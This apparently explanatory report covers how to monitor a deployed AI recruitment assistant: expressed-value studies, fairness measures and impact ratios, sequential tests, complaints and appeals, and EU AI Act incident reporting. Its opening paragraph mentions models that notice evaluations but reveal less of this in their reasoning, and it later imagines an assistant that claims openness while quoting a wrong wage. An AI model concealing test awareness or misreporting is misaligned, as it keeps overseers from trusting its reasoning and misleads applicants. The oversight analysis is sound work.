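Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests works only if the model writes down what influences it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests and reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If models reveal less in their reasoning, a drop in these remarks could mean that they notice fewer tests or that they notice just as many but mention fewer.

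### Values that a model expresses

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied real conversations without starting from a list of violations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements. They then had a Claude model name the values expressed in Claude's replies. If a user complained about a job and Claude suggested asking for different duties, the label might be "personal agency".

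The study identified 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of these conversations, often when people wanted help with something harmful. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and the researchers used them to find conversations in which users might have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

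Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are plausible, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations. They also note that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in its own replies because its training emphasises helpfulness.

The 17% figure for transparency does not mean that Claude was opaque the other 83% of the time. Many conversations gave it no particular occasion to be transparent, and the researchers did not define when it should have been. An assistant can also express a value without acting on it. If the recruitment assistant wrote "I want to be completely open with you about pay" and then quoted the wrong wage, a model used to identify expressed values might well record transparency.

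Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares 309,815 subjective conversations, divided about equally among three models and 20 languages. The researchers grouped the earlier values into 339 broader ones and identified four main scales from those that tended to occur together: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution (getting the task done with confidence). Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian, after the researchers allowed for differences in topic, task and users' own values. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi may therefore get a better impression of it than someone who asks in Russian.

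The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values, and the differences between models are small compared with those between conversations. The researchers gave each language equal weight, which suits the study's purpose of comparing languages but means that an average over the whole sample would not describe Claude's typical conversation.

Anthropic does not know how much of this variation is desirable. Its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, does not specify how those values should vary by language. The study therefore describes Claude's behaviour but cannot show whether it met a requirement on this point, because none exists. The study can still help people decide what to require. If the retail chain saw a similar pattern, it might worry that the assistant was encouraging applicants in some languages when it should have been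 correcting them. It could then require the assistant to correct mistaken beliefs about pay in at least 95% of cases in every language, collect conversations in which applicants held such beliefs, and count how often the assistant failed to correct them.

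## Measuring whether groups are treated fairly

The retail chain has also promised that the ranking will treat groups of applicants fairly. To check this, it needs the shortlisting rate for each group. A single log entry cannot show a difference between groups, and an overall rate can hide one, because an assistant that shortlists a quarter of all applicants may still shortlist men much more often than women. The chain then has to work out whether any gap is larger than chance would produce, and whether it is unfair.

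### Choosing what to compare

The chain has to decide whether to count the applicants whom the assistant scored above the cut-off, those whom recruiters interviewed, or those who got a job. Under the guidelines on hiring tests that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), issued with other federal agencies, the agencies will not usually examine the separate steps of a hiring process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact on a group. A record of the assistant's own behaviour has to be narrower, because recruiters who correct a biased ranking would hide the bias from a count of interviews or hires. The examples below count the applicants on the assistant's shortlist.

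The result can also depend on the time window. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, monitored the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, using an EU database to which large platforms must report such decisions. Software made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Data from a Sunday alone would have shown almost no gap between the languages. The gap is in how Google made its decisions, and does not show that German speakers got worse ones. The retail chain should therefore use whole weeks, and start a new window whenever the provider releases a new version.

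The chain should calculate shortlisting rates separately for each type of job, and combine them only in a way that adjusts for the type of job. Suppose the assistant shortlists 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of applicants for office jobs. If 300 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and 100 men and 300 women apply for office jobs, the assistant shortlists 130 of 400 men and 70 of 400 women. The combined figures suggest a large bias against women, although the assistant treated men and women identically for each type of job.

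### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

Suppose that in March version 3.2 shortlists 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women for one type of job. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73.

Statisticians usually calculate the confidence interval for such a ratio on its logarithm, which has a standard error of about:

√(1/66 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400) = 0.133

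The logarithm of 0.73 is −0.31. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting back, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.95.

The whole interval lies below 1, so the chain has good evidence that the assistant shortlists women at a lower rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of samples. But the chain cannot tell from this record whether the true ratio is below 0.8. If it were exactly 0.8, chance would produce a ratio of 0.73 or lower about a quarter of the time. Six more women on the shortlist would have raised the measured ratio to 0.8. With the same selection rates, the chain would need about nine times as many applicants (3,600 men and 2,700 women) to bring the upper end of the interval just below 0.8.

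The federal agencies' rule of thumb of 0.8 comes from the 1978 guidelines, which call it the four-fifths rule. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment campaign brought in an unusual set of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. They may also infer adverse impact if an employer kept no data and employs few people from a group compared with the group's share of the labour market.

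Raghavan and Kim show in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths ratio as decisive. People often mistake the rule for the law, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) wrongly calls it the dominant American legal test for adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, which is when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group. Courts more often ask whether the gap between groups is statistically significant. Even a significant gap doesn't settle the case, because the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

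Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even the larger firm's gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A test that passes 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, although women fail it ten times as often.

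The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to National Law Review, its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

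The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and the disparate-impact provisions are still in the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends them as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. Burrows argues that the law applies the right test to any screening tool by requiring it to measure what the job requires. The retail chain would still need impact ratios for New York City's bias audits. The federal changes affect who might act on a low ratio but leave the calculation unchanged.

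### Why the measures conflict

The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants were suitable for the job. Measures that do can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same decisions. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs that involve driving a forklift. Fifty applicants in group A are suitable but only 20 in group B are, perhaps because group B has had less access to training. The assistant shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group.

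| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants, out of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate (share of suitable applicants on the shortlist) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of unsuitable applicants on the shortlist) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (share of the shortlist that is suitable) | 80% | 50% |

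The assistant has the same error rates for each group, but its selection rates give an impact ratio of 0.64. Half of the people it shortlists from group B are unsuitable, compared with a fifth from group A, so a recruiter might start to distrust the shortlist for group B.

The provider cannot close the gap between the groups on one of these measures without widening it on another. To raise group B's precision to 80% while still finding 16 suitable people, the assistant could shortlist only four unsuitable people. Group B's false positive rate would fall to 5%, a quarter of group A's, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.40. To equalise the selection rates, the assistant would have to shortlist 50 people from group B, of whom at most 20 could be suitable.

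Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), derived the conflict from a formula that connects the measures:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The base rate is the share of a group that is suitable. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the precision is 100% or the system selects no suitable people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. A given score should mean the same probability of being suitable in every group, the average score of suitable people should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of unsuitable people. All three can hold only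 if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. They could both be right because the recorded reoffending rates differed between Black and white defendants. ProPublica was concerned about the people harmed by wrong predictions, while Northpointe was concerned about whether judges could interpret a score the same way for everyone.

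In hiring, the case for equal true positive rates is that people who can do the job deserve the same chance whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this measure in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity". Critics can reply that somebody has to decide who can do the job, and that past managers' ratings may contain the prejudice that the measure should detect. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it does not depend on such ratings. It also draws attention to unequal access to training, which equal error rates do not address. Critics of this approach object that pressure to equalise selection rates encourages employers to take race into account in individual decisions, and the Trump administration has made this objection part of its case against the guidelines.

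Raghavan and Kim add that a measure useful for detecting a problem afterwards is riskier when developers use it as a target. For example, a provider could raise the women's impact ratio above 0.8 by adding women to the shortlist at random, which would do little for the suitable women the assistant had overlooked.

In an experiment reported in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained models to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. One model, trained to select men and women at equal rates, selected them at rates within half a percentage point of each other, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 32 points.

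The chain therefore cannot choose a measure by calculation. It has to decide which mistakes matter most and who should bear them, and it should do so before it sees the results. Otherwise it could publish whichever measure looked best. Reporting several measures makes that harder, but the software may not display them. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a business doctoral thesis, Narayanan (2025) examined eight tools for building models automatically and found that very few displayed fairness measures by group.

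### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the forklift example, the chain knew who was suitable. In practice, it finds out only about the people it hires. Suppose that 40 of the 66 women on the March shortlist turn out to be suitable. The precision is 61%, but the true positive rate also depends on how many of the 234 women the assistant left off were suitable. It could be anywhere from 15% (40 of 274), if all of them were, to 100%, if none were.

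The chain can narrow this range by interviewing some applicants whom the assistant would have rejected. If it picks 40 of the 234 women at random and judges eight suitable, it can estimate that the assistant missed about 47 suitable women and found 46% of all suitable women. It would have to do the same for the men. This takes recruiters' time, and interviews predict job performance only roughly. But without such a sample, the chain has no sound basis for reporting a true positive rate.

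The chain has to wait for outcomes even for the people it hires. If "suitable" means staying for a year with good reviews, the results for March's hires arrive the following spring, when the provider may have replaced version 3.2 several times. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes the same delay in a test that replayed COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. The researchers fed the records from 2013 and 2014 to a monitor in time order, as if they were arriving live. The outcome was whether somebody reoffended within two years, so the monitor could produce no results for the first two years. The paper treats this as a minor drawback for tools that stay in use for a long time. That is reasonable for a tool that rarely changes, but a frequently updated hiring assistant might never keep one version long enough. In the meantime, the chain can monitor selection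 rates, which are available immediately.

### Group membership that nobody knows

The chain can't calculate any of these measures without knowing who belongs to which group. In the United States, the 1978 guidelines call for employers to keep records of a procedure's impact by sex, race and ethnic group, although a separate EEOC proposal now concerns those records. Employers usually collect this information through a voluntary question on the application form and keep the answers from recruiters and the assistant. Some people decline to answer, and those who fear discrimination may be more likely to decline. The chain should report how many answers are missing and check whether people who didn't answer have a different selection rate from those who did.

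Another option is to infer each person's group. One American method uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Employers can also guess sex from first names, but Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

These errors can change the verdict. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for men and 22% for women, as in March, but a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other one. If the errors have nothing to do with who gets shortlisted, the measured rates become:

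- inferred men: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 22% = 28.4%
- inferred women: 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 30% = 23.6%

The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.83, above the four-fifths line, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed. Random errors of this kind make groups look more alike. Errors related to the outcome can hide a gap or exaggerate it, for instance if the method identifies members of a minority mainly in poor neighbourhoods where applicants have fewer qualifications. The chain can estimate the errors by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, much as it used human labels to correct the chat grader.

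European data-protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, health and several other characteristics, though not sex or age. Inferring ethnicity does not avoid the restriction, because data that indirectly reveal such a characteristic can also count as sensitive. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, were not adequate. They had to restrict access to the data and delete them once they had corrected the bias. This exception covered the assistant's provider but not the retail chain that deploys it, even though the chain has the applicants' data.

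The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for what became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 would have extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary" in places. Only the adopted text has legal force, so before the chain collects ethnicity data in its EU shops, its lawyers should confirm that it covers deployers and check which standard of necessity it sets.

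### Why monthly checks produce false alarms

If the chain tests for a gap every month at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups' true rates are equal. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five comparisons a month, or 60 independent tests a year, the chance rises to about 95%, so someone who searches through enough months and groups will nearly always find a "significant" gap.

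The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5% by 12 gives a threshold of about 0.4%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. But the chain would then miss more real gaps. The March result, which chance would produce about 2% of the time, would no longer count as significant.

Retesting the running total each month does not solve the problem either. An ordinary significance test assumes that the data are tested once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the chain keeps testing as data accumulate and stops as soon as the result is significant, each test adds to the risk of a false alarm, which becomes practically certain if there is no limit on the number of tests.

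### Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that the chain can check after every decision. They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. For each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, she chooses her stake before she sees the decisions. Her money is then multiplied by:

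1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result)

A result is 1 for an applicant on the shortlist and 0 for anyone else. With a stake of 0.2, her money grows by 20% if only the man makes the shortlist, and shrinks by 20% if only the woman does. If both or neither do, it stays the same. When the selection rates are equal, she can expect neither to gain nor to lose, whatever rule she uses to choose her stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The chain can raise an alarm at $20 and keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, however often it checks.

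Being free to look at any time makes the test slower to find a gap. At the March rates of 30% and 22%, a sceptic who always staked 0.2 would typically need about 360 pairs to reach $20, but only 300 women applied. An ordinary test, planned in advance for the end of March, would have found the gap sooner. Chugg and colleagues' sceptic also does not know the best stake at the start, so she adjusts it as results come in.

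The researchers compared the betting test with two ways of repeating an ordinary test, using credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating the ordinary test without correction was sometimes faster, but had a false-alarm rate of around one in two. Making the threshold stricter for each new batch controlled false alarms while conditions stayed the same, but usually took longer than betting to find a real gap. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit, while the stricter repeated tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

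The method has a version for organisations that tolerate small gaps. The sceptic splits her money between two bets, one that men's selection rate exceeds women's by more than the tolerance and one on the reverse. The closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the longer the test takes. With a true gap of eight percentage points and a tolerance of five, it takes at least seven times as long as a test for any gap at all. The chain could adapt the test to the four-fifths rule by betting on 0.8 times the man's result minus the woman's. At the March rates, it would need about 4,600 pairs to show that the ratio was below 0.8, even with the best constant stake.

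The absence of an alarm does not prove fairness, because the sceptic may not have had enough data. Chugg and colleagues also do not guarantee that the test will detect a gap that opens and then closes again. If the chain restarts the test at $1 for each of twelve new versions, each test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm is again 46%. The chain can avoid this by dividing the 5% among the versions it expects in a year.

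*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that give a running estimate of bias instead of an alarm. They update the estimate after every event, and its margin of error shrinks as data accumulate. Some of the margins hold at all times simultaneously, which is necessary for a dashboard that managers watch all year. Others give a weaker guarantee that holds only at each time taken separately, which is enough for a report on a date that the chain fixed in advance.

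Pitsiorlas and colleagues made it possible for an audit to stop early with a finding of compliance. Their auditor queries a model with one record at a time, up to 4,000, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the gap between groups is above or below five percentage points. They ran each audit of their income-prediction models 20 times.

| Gap tested | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
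|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult data | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rates, California census data | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rates, Adult data | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The auditor quickly found a gap far above the tolerance but usually reached no conclusion about one just above it. A test that used all the available records for the last case was right every time, as expected, because the researchers had calculated the "true" gap from the same records. The researchers do not guarantee an exact limit on errors, and in one other case the auditor wrongly rejected a compliant model in two of 20 runs. The California audit needed only 708 queries when the auditor had the model's raw internal scores as well as its decisions. But that audit compared average scores, so it could not strictly establish whether the decisions met the tolerance.

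The software by Baumeister and colleagues is closer to something a retail chain could install. A user can write a fairness rule in one line, such as one that raises an alarm when the gap between two groups' selection rates exceeds a chosen threshold, and watch the rates on a live chart. The software can hold early estimates near a starting value until enough data arrive, which reduces large swings in the first days. However, the alarm goes off whenever the estimate crosses the threshold, and the paper describes no limit on how often this will happen by chance alone. The chain could use the chart to notice possible problems, then run a betting test on the same decisions before reporting a gap as real.

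## Complaints, appeals and incident reports

A recruitment assistant can fail in ways that the retail chain's tests weren't designed to find. If the chat window doesn't work with a blind applicant's screen reader, she can't ask questions and may never apply. She would then be missing from both the sample of chat answers and the selection rates, and the chain would learn of the problem only if somebody reported it.

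### What people notice

People can complain without knowing what the chain decided to measure. An applicant can object that "up to $22 an hour" misled her, even if the chain's definition of honesty covers only false statements. If the log contains the answer she quotes, her complaint can support an event finding. It may also give the chain a reason to change its definition.

Feedback buttons produce more responses but less detail. They record how someone felt when reading an answer, so an applicant may give a thumbs-up to an incorrect wage figure because she liked it. Unhappy people are also more likely to respond, as a workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues remarked.

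Staff overrides can reveal mistakes that applicants cannot see. Suppose recruiters in one city keep interviewing people with foreign forklift licences whom the assistant ranked below the cut-off. They probably know that the licences are valid and that the assistant ignores this. The chain should ask recruiters to give a reason for each override, because a recruiter might also override the ranking to help a friend. A low override rate is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

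An appeal gives the applicant a chance to supply new evidence. Ms Nowak, whose licence check failed because an agent misspelled her name, could send a copy of her licence and expose the mistake, evidence of which was scattered across several logs. But she would first have to know that the licence was the problem, so appeals work much better when rejections come with reasons.

### Why the number of complaints misleads

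The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = events × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

The chain's sample suggested about 600 false chat answers in March. If one in five applicants who get a false answer notice the error, and one in 20 of those complain, the chain receives 600 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 6 complaints. The next table shows what could happen in later months if the number of chat answers stays the same.

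| Month | False answers | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: complaint form is hard to find | 600 | 20% | 5% | 6 |
| April: link to the form in every chat | 600 | 20% | 10% | 12 |
| May: provider halves the false answers | 300 | 20% | 10% | 6 |
| June: new version makes more errors, but more convincingly | 1,200 | 5% | 10% | 6 |

Complaints double in April although the assistant's behaviour doesn't change. The number of complaints is the same in March, May and June, but the number of false answers varies fourfold. A manager whose bonus depended on reducing complaints could also earn it by hiding the complaint form again.

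To compare busy months with quiet ones, the chain needs to divide the number of complaints by the number of answers. If it receives 12 complaints about 40,000 answers in December, the rate is 0.3 per 1,000, the same as in March. However, this calculation does not correct for changes in how many people notice or report a problem. Small counts also vary by chance. If two equally busy months had the same underlying complaint rate and 18 complaints in total, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 6 would occur about 24% of the time.

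The chain can estimate how many false answers go unreported by comparing its complaints with a random sample. The sample's 95% interval for March was about 345 to 1,035 false answers, so six complaints amount to one for every 60 to 170 false answers. The chain could also ask the 12 applicants in the sample who received false answers whether they had noticed. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but if none had noticed, a better complaint form would probably achieve little.

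People also differ in how likely they are to complain. An applicant who still hopes for a job may not want to annoy the company, and one who writes poor English may find the form difficult. Dai and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that people may not report problems if reporting is too burdensome or they don't know they can. If the chain collected complaints only in English and received few from Polish speakers, it would learn almost nothing about how the assistant treated them.

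### What the overturn rate measures

Suppose the chain rejects 4,000 applicants in March. Eighty appeal, and a senior recruiter decides that 32 of them should have had an interview. The overturn rate is 40%. If the chain applied this rate to all 4,000, it would conclude that it had wrongly rejected 1,600 people.

Applicants who appeal are not a random sample, because people with a strong case have more reason to try. Even if every appeal decision was right, the appeals show only that 32 rejections were wrong and 48 were right, so the error rate among all 4,000 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.8%. The second recruiter's check of 200 rejected applications gives a better estimate if the chain picks them at random. She disagreed with 30 of the rejections, which puts the error rate at 15%, or about 600 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 820.

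The overturn rate can also be lower than the error rate. Applicants whom the assistant rejected because of a hidden bias may not know they have grounds to appeal, while confident but unsuitable applicants appeal anyway. The senior recruiter may be reluctant to contradict a colleague, or may defer to the assistant's score.

A fairer appeals process can lower the overturn rate. If the chain adds an appeal button to every rejection email, it might receive 200 appeals and uphold 50. The overturn rate would drop from 40% to 25%, even though the assistant has not improved and the chain has corrected 18 more mistakes. The chain should therefore publish the numbers of rejections, appeals and reversals as well as the percentage.

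An American lawsuit from 2023, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, shows how easily people confuse the overturn rate on appeal with the error rate across all decisions. The complaint alleged that a tool for predicting how long older patients would need care had a 90% error rate, because patients won over 90% of their appeals against denials. It also estimated that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Such a high overturn rate is a good reason to investigate the other denials, but it cannot establish how many of them were wrong.

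Outsiders often lack even these figures. Rao and colleagues quote the researcher Kevin Klyman, who found little information about how AI developers respond when users break their rules or whether those users can appeal.

### Incident databases and older reporting schemes

Before an AI incident enters a public database, somebody usually also has to publish a story about it. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, which its editors check, but relies heavily on press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage". The press will almost certainly not report a warehouse worker's unexplained rejection, though it would probably report a famous company's chatbot insulting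 a customer.

These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but their totals are poor evidence of how often it does. A rise could mean more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Without knowing how often the systems are used, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these totals. Rao and colleagues also cite Agarwal and Nene's finding that each database has its own criteria, so totals from different databases are not directly comparable. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and concluded that some uncertainty in such records is unavoidable, partly because it is often unclear where one incident ends and another begins.

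Medicine has had reporting schemes for decades, and they miss a great deal. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of hospitals' problems with medical devices reached the Food and Drug Administration. More serious problems were less likely to be reported, so AI monitoring should not assume that people will report even the worst failures. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

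Even when reporting is compulsory, the number of reports depends partly on how well companies detect incidents. In 2021, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Its first summary, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes with driver assistance over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled, so they do not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. Some manufacturers also receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others have to wait for a customer or the police to tell them, so a company with better monitoring can look worse because it learns of more crashes.

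Companies have other reasons not to report incidents. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations had few incentives to report them and that some benefit from withholding information. The provider of the recruitment assistant might worry that an honest report would help an applicant sue it.

### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, to judge whether the system still complies. Waiting for complaints would therefore not be enough. The amount of monitoring should be proportionate to the risks.

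The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a standard template as originally intended. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

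- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For a recruitment assistant, the third is the most relevant because it can include unlawful discrimination. A "widespread infringement" is roughly a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states.

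The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives final deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | The assistant unlawfully discriminates against applicants in several EU countries |
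| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A system that controls a power grid fails |
| Death | 10 days | A medical system recommends a fatal dose |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | The assistant unlawfully discriminates in one country |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider of the assistant therefore could not replace version 3.2 without telling them first if that would leave investigators unable to test it.

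The parties also have different evidence about the cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares a developer that can inspect a model's internals, a deployer that has only logs and settings, and an outside investigator who sees only inputs and outputs. Each can support only weaker conclusions than the one before. The retail chain might show that scores fell for one group after an update, but it would need the developer's help to find out whether new training data caused the drop.

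Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If the same company developed both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The start date of these duties is less clear. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their main requirements. The Commission argued, in slides circulated in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. Its example was a different article, but the same reasoning would delay reporting on recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. *Performance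 monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, instead treats both articles as applicable since August 2026 to certain AI in regulated products. The Commission's reading fits the structure of the Act better, though its slides discussed a proposal and do not bind courts.

The reporting duty might not apply to an older assistant even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. If the provider keeps selling version 3.2 with the same design, it may never have to report an incident under Article 73. If it releases version 3.3, someone will have to decide whether the design has changed significantly.

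The European Commission had to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. The draft is partly meant to align European reporting with the OECD's work on incidents. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had warned that authorities would struggle to apply the threshold for a "serious" incident uniformly. It also remains uncertain whether the Act's reporting duties cover some events. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

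### Harm that nobody reports

Suppose version 3.3 takes three points off the score of anyone with a career break. Of the 800 such applicants in a month, 40 miss the shortlist because of it. Each receives an ordinary rejection and cannot tell what her score would otherwise have been. She is very unlikely to notice the problem, so the expected number of complaints is close to zero, however good the complaint form is. Over two years, almost a thousand applicants would miss the shortlist this way, and there may be no reports.

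Paeth and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, ask how incident reporting can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable to each of them. Small losses can also go unreported even when people notice them. An applicant who wastes ten minutes on a useless chat is unlikely to spend another ten complaining, but if this happens to 3,000 people, together they lose 500 hours.

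Pooling individual reports can help if at least some people complain. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues look for groups that a system may be harming disproportionately, using adapted statistical tests that remain valid as reports accumulate. Suppose applicants with career breaks make up 16% of all applicants but 40% of those who complain, which makes them 3.5 times as likely to complain as other applicants. This could mean that the assistant treats them worse, or that they are more likely to complain about the same treatment. The chain would have to compare scores and selection rates to find out.

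If no individual can notice a harm, the chain has to make that comparison without waiting for a complaint. In EU shops, this may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The amended AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, allows deployers as well as providers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases, subject to safeguards. It does not oblige deployers to look for such biases.

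The incident reporting deadlines in Article 73 run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a chain that never compares groups of applicants may not become aware of discrimination. The provider should be less likely to miss it, because Article 72 requires the provider to collect data actively. However, the provider may have no data on applicants' ethnicity or career breaks unless the chain supplies them.

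## Protecting records from alteration while protecting privacy

A company that finds discrimination in its own logs has a reason to change them, and an applicant who sues can reasonably suspect that it did. The retail chain's log is therefore much stronger evidence if outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. Cryptographic methods make this possible, but they reveal deletions as clearly as edits, which is a problem when the log contains private conversations that the retailer must eventually delete.

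### Hash chains

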